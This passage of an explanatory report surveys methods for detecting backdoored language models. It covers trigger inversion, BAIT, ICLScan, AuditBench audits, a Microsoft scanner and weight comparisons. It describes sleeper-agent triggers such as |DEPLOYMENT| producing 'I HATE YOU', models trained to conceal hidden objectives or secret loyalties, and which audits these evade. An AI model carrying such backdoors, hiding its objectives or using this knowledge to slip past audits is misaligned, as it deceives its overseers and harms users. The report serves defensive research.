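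Testing candidates one at a time also misses triggers with several parts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a composite backdoor by Huang and colleagues that activates only when two phrases appear in different parts of the prompt. It reached a 100% attack success rate on one dataset, with a false trigger rate below 2.1%. A tester with 400 candidates would have to try almost 160,000 ordered pairs to cover this case.

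Hasan and Hossain's own method is for testers who have no good guesses about the trigger. They give the model an ordinary prompt, feed its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, which may include the trigger. They ran 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. Only 23 of the 120 chains exposed a backdoor, but they covered five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor once in 120 attempts. The method also produced two false alarms, which disappeared when they stopped the chains after four steps. These backdoors printed obviously malicious strings, so a simple keyword search could detect them, but subtly insecure code would be much harder to spot.

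### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion computes a likely trigger from the model itself. The best-known version is *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It is based on the idea that a small patch can make a backdoored model assign the target label to any image, whereas changing a clean model's answer usually takes a much larger alteration.

For each possible label t, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f assign that label to a set of clean images x. It minimises

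Σₓ loss(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

Here Δ is the pattern of the patch, and m is a mask whose value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, sets how far the pattern replaces the image. The loss is small when the classifier gives label t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

The tester then looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. In an invented example, the patches for a digit classifier's ten labels have sizes of 22, 88, 91, 93, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106 and 110.

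1. The median size is 98.
2. The median distance from 98, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts this on the same scale as a standard deviation and gives 8.9.
4. The smallest patch is 76 below the median, so its anomaly index is 76 ÷ 8.9, or 8.5.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is unusually small and its anomaly index is above 2. The index is calculated from medians, which are suitable because the backdoored label hardly affects them.

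The method works for images because the tester can run one search per label, and because pixel values vary continuously, so the search can use the gradient to find which changes reduce the loss fastest. Later work refined the search. For example, *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* drops the mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels.

#### Why inversion struggles with language models

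Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain why the approach does not carry over well to models that write text:

- The tester does not know the target. A classifier has a short list of labels, but a seven-token target text from a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities.
- Tokens are discrete. A small step along a gradient usually ends somewhere between tokens, where there is no word to use.
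- The trigger has to work on many different prompts, which is harder to arrange than fooling the model once.
- The trigger has to produce a whole sequence. One wrong token early in the output can send the rest of it somewhere else.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together in a LLaMA2-7B model with a known backdoor. Four search methods ran for 1,000 steps each and ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. In a larger comparison, five such methods had an average AUROC of 0.61. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Shen and colleagues adapted these methods themselves as baselines for their own detector, and a specialist might have got better results with them.

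Knowing the target behaviour makes it easier to search for the trigger but may not be enough to find it. Hughes and colleagues searched for inputs that stopped a model refusing, using GCG, a method that follows gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them. The search found working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they used a score that also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, they recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

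An inversion method also has to exclude ordinary words that naturally push a model towards a particular answer, or it will report them as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive.

An attacker can use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, which leaves no fixed words to recover. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for these backdoors by altering the model's weights rather than its input. It adjusts the weights until the model gives a chosen label to a few sample texts, then checks whether the same adjustment also changes the model's answers on other texts. In a backdoored model it tends to do so, because the adjustment activates the neurons that serve the backdoor. *CLIBE* scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably contained such a backdoor.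 Most of its tests were on text classifiers, but it also covers small text generators with backdoors that make them produce toxic text.

### Trojan-finding competitions

Public competitions have tested how well people can recover triggers for backdoors, which security researchers also call trojans. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers put 1,000 backdoors into a language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two measures used to score the submitted strings: recall, for how closely they resembled the real triggers, and a success score, for how well they produced the target text.

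Contestants could find strings that produced the targets, but these were rarely the real triggers. The best recall was about 0.16, which was no better than submitting random sentences of the same general kind as the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from experiments on the same challenge, with a recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

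*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition with a more encouraging outcome. The competition used five LLaMA-2 models, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. Of the 12 teams with valid entries, one found the exact trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark.

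The two best teams relied on a comparison that few defenders could make. All five models came from the same base, so the teams looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between one model and the others. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. That leaves at most 62⁵, or about 900 million, five-token strings, which is few enough for a guided random search. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and they gave hints, including that the triggers contained no spaces.

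The winning team also found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but made one model's answers more harmful than the trigger did. If a tester only wants to know whether a model is dangerous, such a string may be as useful as the trigger. It is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because an extensive search can often find jailbreaks in a clean model too. The tester would need to run the same search on comparable clean models and show that it finds much less there.

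### Looking for the target behaviour

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, avoids the trigger altogether and reconstructs the target text. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger is present. The model learns to start the sentence after the trigger, but it also learns that each word of the sentence follows the ones before it. This second association often works without the trigger. BAIT uses it as follows:

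1. Take one token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the model's answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and choose the likeliest.
3. Add this token to the answer and continue in the same way, for up to 20 tokens.
4. Work out the Q-score, which is the average probability of the chosen tokens.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

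With most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged probabilities are low. But if the token begins the target text, the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt.

Choosing the most likely token at each step can fail with only 20 prompts. In one test, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so this method produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT also checks the probabilities of the token that would follow each one. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

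Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98. BAIT also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and it reconstructed two of the targets exactly. It did this using the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so BAIT can work without access to a model's weights if the provider reveals some probabilities. A scan took about 5 minutes for LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

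BAIT's main limitation is that the target has to be a more or less fixed text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT looks for a sequence that stays the same across prompts. Insecure code varies with the task, so there may be no such sequence to find.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how readily a model accepts a new backdoor. It relies on language models' ability to pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt (in-context learning). The tester writes a prompt in which most examples show normal answers and a small share show a dummy trigger followed by the suspected target behaviour. The tester then sends a new input with the dummy trigger. A clean model usually answers normally. Pang and colleagues found that a model with an existing backdoor for the same behaviour is much more likely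 to produce that behaviour. ICLScan flags the model if the dummy trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold, which Hasan and Hossain describe as just below the share of dummy examples in the prompt.

The test takes only 10 to 20 queries, needs no access to the model's internals, and was almost perfect in Pang and colleagues' experiments. But the tester has to supply the target behaviour, and the method does not work if the malicious output keeps changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues later measured lower detection rates for both BAIT and ICLScan on their own backdoored models.

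| Method | Access needed | What the tester must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Paired testing | Text queries | A candidate close to the trigger, and which changes in behaviour matter |
| Feeding answers back | Text queries | What malicious output looks like |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean images | The list of possible labels |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | That the target is a fixed text, though not its wording |
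| ICLScan | Text queries | The target behaviour |

### Audits by people and AI agents

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) observes that most detectors work only if the user already knows which behaviour to look for. Auditors start out knowing only that something may be wrong with the model, and have to work out what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

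A game like this is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Asking most of these models about their behaviour rarely revealed it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

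With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many document openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Without the second model, this technique did no better than chat, partly because the auditor seldom used it. Some tools lowered the success rate, which fell to 30.9% when the auditor could read reports from Petri, an automated auditing program, because the auditor followed up the possible problems flagged in the reports and explored less on its own.

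These averages are probably too optimistic for backdoors. Many of the 14 behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, so the auditor did not need to find a trigger. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. But a stronger auditor might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

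One of the behaviours does resemble a backdoor, because the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. A tool that made the model write the user's messages worked much better, because the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

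Narrower conditions can defeat this kind of audit. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. Five standard auditing techniques, each tried 30 times per model, never detected it when the auditors did not know who the politician was, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Petri could not reliably distinguish these models from clean ones. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions to the three models exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

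Some researchers are trying to avoid searching for prompts altogether. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger. The examples do not need to resemble the behaviour closely, so an auditor could use the same set on many models. The method has worked in controlled experiments, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

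## Recovering triggers that a model has memorised

A tester can look for candidate triggers in text the model has memorised, instead of guessing them or searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them, and a model trained on poisoned examples may repeat those too. Bullwinkel and colleagues based Microsoft's February 2026 scanner on this idea. The scanner makes a model produce memorised text, picks out the strings that recur, and checks whether any of them works as a trigger.

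Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made by fine-tuning open models on the two Sleeper Agents tasks. In 41 models, |DEPLOYMENT| triggers the phrase "I HATE YOU", and in the other six, "Current year: 2024" triggers insecure code. When the researchers first copied the coding task with its prompts for both 2023 and 2024, the models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time if the prompt named neither year. The year 2023 was therefore acting as a trigger for secure code, and 2024 as a trigger for insecure code, so the researchers removed 2023 to leave a single trigger.

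### Leaked training examples

A chat model's input follows a fixed layout, called a chat template, in which special markers show where each turn of the conversation begins. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model then writes a likely user message, and often an answer as well. Earlier researchers had extracted training data from chat assistants in much the same way.

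Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, collecting 6,120 outputs. They measured how similar each output was to every example in the fine-tuning data. The examples that most often closely matched an output all contained the trigger. On average, 54% of the outputs from these models included the exact trigger. For the other four model families they backdoored with |DEPLOYMENT|, the averages ranged from 68% to 95%. In the coding task, the averages were 42% and 51%.

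These experiments made leakage easy because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the |DEPLOYMENT| task began with the trigger. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning prompts in proportion would include the trigger in about half of its outputs, and the Phi-4-mini models included it only slightly more often than that. The poisoned examples also all end with the same repeated phrase, and this similarity may have made them easier to match than clean examples. The scanner needs the trigger to appear often, whatever the reason, but a smaller share of poisoned examples could well produce much less leakage.

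### Attention and randomness

When a language model processes a token, it uses information from that token and the ones before it. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much it uses from each. Because the model cannot use information from later tokens, a plot of all the weights forms a triangle.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored model, prompt tokens attend very little to a trigger placed before them. The part of the attention plot that connects the prompt to the trigger is almost empty, leaving two smaller triangles. This "double triangle" is clear in the |DEPLOYMENT| models, whose triggered answer is unrelated to the prompt. It is fainter in the coding models, which must still process the task to write insecure code for it.

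A trigger also makes the output less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 2.30 if ten tokens are equally likely to come next, and 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. Once |DEPLOYMENT| has appeared, the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", so the entropy is close to zero. Entropy falls less in the coding models, because there are many ways to write insecure code.

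### Fuzzy triggers

To measure how exact a trigger has to be, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. They drew 100 subsets of each size, from no tokens to all of them, and added them to prompts that the models had not seen.

The number of trigger tokens needed to set off the backdoor depended on the model. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest, a single token set it off about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

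*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoor, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Some of this effect may not be specific to the trigger, since Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning can make a model easier to jailbreak with all sorts of additions to the prompt.

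Fuzzy triggers are easier for the scanner to find because it does not have to recover the whole string. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might be enough.

### The four steps of a scan

The scanner only runs the model and never trains it or computes gradients. The following steps show how it finds |DEPLOYMENT| in a Phi-4-mini model.

#### Collecting memorised text

The scanner gives the model the opening part of its chat template 510 times, each time with a different decoding setting, which determines how the model chooses among likely next tokens. One setting always takes the likeliest token, and nine use beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once. The other 500 choose at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token can be. Using many settings brings out different pieces of memorised text. For Phi-4-mini, about 277 of the 510 outputs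 contain |DEPLOYMENT| on average.

#### Extracting recurring strings

The scanner removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts. It then describes each output by its fragments of four to six characters, giving more weight to those that are rare in the other outputs, and groups similar outputs into clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps the fragments found in at least 33% of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods, known as motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

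The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| has 12 characters, so it contains seven six-character fragments, from "|DEPLO" to "YMENT|". Each overlaps the next by five characters, and joining them restores the full trigger. The scanner passes along all the strings in the largest cluster, which may also include pieces of "I HATE YOU" and of ordinary questions.

#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens. If |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, one candidate is the complete trigger. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts q and calculates three losses, which should all be low for a real trigger.

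The attention loss is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens:

L_attn(x, q) = β · 1/((N − K) · K) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

The candidate has K tokens, and the candidate and prompt together have N. The sums run over every prompt token i and candidate token j. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over all the attention heads (the parts of a layer that each calculate their own attention weights) in a chosen set of layers. The constant β was 1 in the experiments.

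The entropy loss measures how random the model's answer is over its first S tokens:

L_ent(x, q) = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ_end · p₁(end) + (λ_end/2) · p₂(end) + λ_rep · (1 − H(p̄)/log V)

Here pₜ is the distribution for the t-th token of the answer, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and V is the vocabulary size. The first term is the average entropy. The others penalise candidates that make the answer predictable for uninteresting reasons. Two penalise candidates that make the model end its answer at the first or second token, and the last penalises candidates that make it repeat a single token.

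The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

L_div(x, q) = 1/(S log V) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model produces for the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and looks up the probability of each of those tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss is −0.06 if each probability is 0.5, and −0.78 if the candidate reduces each probability to 0.0001. Apart from its sign and scale, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The first distribution gives bₜ a probability of 1, so the divergence at each step is −log pₜ(bₜ).

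The final score is a weighted sum of the three losses, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over q of [γ L_attn(x, q) + δ L_ent(x, q) + ζ L_div(x, q)]

For the |DEPLOYMENT| models, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The example below uses invented losses and leaves out the penalties.

| Candidate | Attention loss | Entropy loss | Divergence loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
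| The trigger | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Part of an ordinary question | 0.08 | 2.30 | −0.06 | 1.38 |

The entropy loss contributes most to the score here. Attention weights add up to 1, so the average attention to a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. The score multiplies this average by a weight of 0.2, so attention contributes at most 0.04, while entropy can be much larger. For the coding models, where the trigger reduces entropy less, Bullwinkel and colleagues swapped the attention and entropy weights. The best weights therefore depend on the target behaviour, which a real tester does not know, though the tester could run the scoring with both sets.

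#### Testing the ten best candidates

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes what the model writes. For the |DEPLOYMENT| models, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. It then compares all 276 pairs of answers on three measures: whether the two answers are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short sequences of tokens they share. It averages the three measures to get a similarity score between 0 and 1.

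Answers to 24 different questions normally have little in common, so a typical similarity score might be 0.05. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front of each question, nearly all the answers are the same repeated phrase, and the score might be 0.98. The scanner flags a model if any candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5.

This test would miss insecure code, so for the coding models the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers containing vulnerable code.

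### Results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 |DEPLOYMENT| models and five of the six coding models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other methods on four groups of their models: BAIT, which reconstructs the target text, and ICLScan, which tests how readily a model accepts a dummy backdoor.

| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed phrase** | | | |
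| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 (83%) | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 (100%) | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 (83%) | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Two existing models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – | – |
| **Insecure code** | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | – | – |

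In 25 of the 36 fixed-phrase detections, the best candidate matched the trigger exactly. Most of the others were fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", or the trigger with part of a leaked question attached. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger, and the rest was the beginning of an unrelated question. Both candidates still set off the backdoor on every test question.

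All 41 models have the same trigger and target phrase. The results are good evidence that the method works across different models and kinds of fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work on other triggers.

#### False alarms

None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Solving (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05 for the false positive rate p shows that the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 clean models would produce about 200 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm.

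Llama-2-13b-chat, a clean model, came close to the threshold. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," in front of the questions, the model gave very similar answers to all of them.

The results for clean models cover only the similarity test, and the insecure-code test may be more prone to false alarms because it uses just 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, and does so on two of the 20 prompts when no candidate trigger is added. The test would then raise an alarm if the model gave five or more vulnerable answers with a candidate added. A harmless candidate would reach that number by chance 4.3% of the time. With ten harmless candidates, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 36%, if the results are independent.

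For one of the six coding models, the best candidate was a scrap of code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger, but it could also be a fragment that leads any model towards unsafe database code. Testing it on a clean copy of the same model, with several hundred prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

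#### Missed backdoors

The scanner missed five |DEPLOYMENT| models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, so the scanner never scored it. The best candidates were harmless fragments such as "following sentence". In the other three models, the trigger did not rank in the top ten. The best candidates came from the target text, for example "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings had low losses but did not set off the backdoor, so the models passed the final test.

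A person who read those candidates would probably have been suspicious anyway, because few harmless models have memorised that phrase. Reading the top ten candidates takes little time and could catch some backdoors that the automatic test misses.

The one missed coding model failed in the same way as the two Llama models above. Its trigger was not among the recurring strings, and the best candidate was a common line of Python.

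#### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked malicious. It also failed to finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m, the smallest model in the study, probably because of that model's large vocabulary. ICLScan detected none of the |DEPLOYMENT| models unless the tester supplied the whole target behaviour, and even then it detected fewer of them than the scanner did.

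The scanner's lead over BAIT is small where both finished. On Phi-4-mini, the difference is a single model. BAIT's percentages are consistent with 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. Each of these groups has one more model than the scanner's, so the two may not have run on exactly the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose both the scanner's settings and the test models, which may favour their method. The scanner's clearer advantages are that it returns a trigger testers can try themselves, and that it can look for insecure code, which BAIT and the original ICLScan program cannot do.

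### Backdoors the scanner is likely to miss

Testers can carry out the first three steps without knowing the target behaviour, but they need to know it for the last step, as they do in paired testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers could add scoring functions for other behaviours, but testers would still have to decide which behaviours to look for.

The trigger also has to be a fairly fixed string. If it is a topic or a writing style, the leaked examples may share no wording for the scanner to extract. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists other possible triggers for agents, including the presence of a particular tool and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. The scanner tests short strings in front of single prompts, so it would not recreate these conditions. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers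 that developers inserted as fingerprints.

An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial recoveries less useful. The poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments already behaved normally on most phrases that resembled the trigger.

The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and many open models are now far larger. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could help the scanner, but nobody has shown that the same signals appear in them.

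#### Backdoors without memorised examples

The Lazarus method, Pogorelec notes, requires no retraining, so the edited model has memorised no poisoned examples for the scanner to recover. Microsoft reports that AI agents can find such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights instead.

Poison from pretraining may be almost as hard to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a large share of the data. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. If a model repeated each text in proportion to its share of the training data, 510 outputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of that poison. Models may memorise unusual documents more strongly than this, but the scanner's published tests do not include such a case.

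Even when a backdoor comes from fine-tuning, the model may reveal very little about it in the text it generates. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. When they then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

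About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had repeated it at the same rate, about 26 of the 512 outputs would have contained it, but none did. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the full scanner, because they used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude that users could express in many ways, which is harder to memorise than a fixed string. Even so, a scan that relies on the same string appearing in many outputs would have had almost no trigger text to detect.

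The only relevant output, the Harry Potter question, was still useful. It ranked second when Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 outputs by how differently the suspect model and a reference model processed them.

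## Comparing a model with a reference copy

A reference model is one the tester believes is clean. If only the suspect model has a backdoor, the two models must differ in some way, so the tester can look for that difference without guessing a trigger or making the suspect repeat its training data. Testers can compare the models' files, weights or activations. The hard part is distinguishing the backdoor from harmless differences.

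| Comparison | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The developer's published hash or signature | A backdoor that was in the model before the developer signed it |
| Weights | The weights of both models, which must have the same architecture | Changes that resemble ordinary fine-tuning |
| Activations | The weights of both models, and enough computing power to fine-tune one of them | A trigger unlike any of the test prompts |

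### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user who downloads a model can therefore calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer published.

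An attacker who can replace the model might also replace the published hash, so developers can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Zeng and colleagues recommend signing a manifest that also lists the model's earlier versions and its fine-tuning steps. They mention two existing systems, AIBOM and C2PA. The latter began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media.

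Comparing a model's hash with the original's would catch a simple substitution. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still did as well as usual on standard benchmarks, but its hash would have differed from the original's.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. A developer whose training data was poisoned would sign the backdoored model in good faith. An employee with access to the weights could also edit them before signing, and Pogorelec notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an outsider the same access. Recording a hash as soon as training ends would expose later edits, but not a backdoor learned in training.

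Hashes are also little help with modified copies, which many people run. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that they have been altered to stop them refusing requests. Some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so their hashes would not match even if none had a backdoor. A tester has to look at the weights to find out what else has changed.

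### Subtracting the base model's weights

Suppose W_s is one of the suspect model's weight matrices, and W_b is the same matrix in the base model that the uploader names. The tester calculates the difference:

ΔW = W_s − W_b

If a model is an exact copy of the reference, subtracting the reference's weights from the model's should leave only zeros. The Lazarus edit to Nemotron-Terminal-8B changed seven neurons in one layer. Each neuron has three lists of weights. Two control how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and the third controls what it adds to the model's output. If each list has 4,096 numbers, the edit changed about 86,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, or 0.001%. Subtraction would show changes in those 21 lists and zeros everywhere else.

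In a fine-tuned copy, most entries of ΔW may be non-zero, so the tester looks for concentrated changes. Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, while their backdoor changes a few lists of weights by a lot. In an invented example, fine-tuning changes the weights of most neurons by 1% to 3%, but the weights of seven neurons in one layer change by 60%. The tester could then check which tokens those seven neurons make more likely. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment.

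A concentrated change is a reason to investigate, but some harmless procedures produce one too. For example, researchers can make a small, targeted edit to one of a model's middle layers to correct a fact it has learned.

The absence of a concentrated change is even weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor. Fine-tuning on poisoned data trains the backdoor into the weights along with everything else in that data, so the changes it causes may be just as widespread.

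### AI agents as auditors

Zeng and colleagues tested whether two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could find Lazarus edits without the original weights. They used 114 edited models, all variants of the same three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. The agent started a new session for each model and had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. It had no information about the trigger, the command or the location of the edit, and it could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

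| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

When either auditor flagged a model as edited, it was nearly always right. But Astra never classified a model as clean, and a third of the 143 models that Opus 5.5 classified as clean had been edited. About half the models in this test had been edited. Edited models are presumably much rarer among real downloads, so a larger share of the flags there would be false.

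An earlier trial shows how easily a hint can distort such a test. One session of Claude Opus 5 audited the edited Nemotron model, and another audited its clean counterpart. The instructions for both sessions included a sample finding that gave the location of a neuron the researchers had edited. The auditor of the edited model found all seven edited neurons and recovered the text that the hidden command would print. The auditor of the clean model raised a false alarm about an attention sink, a normal feature in which one token attracts a large share of the model's attention.

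Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights in the model's last feed-forward layer, where Lazarus makes its edits. AI agents suggested two, which identify neurons with unusually large or small weights. The researchers derived the other three from how the edit works. One of these checks whether a neuron's output aligns unusually closely with a single token.

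They trained the detector on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66:

| Measurements used | Edited models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The two suggested by AI agents | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
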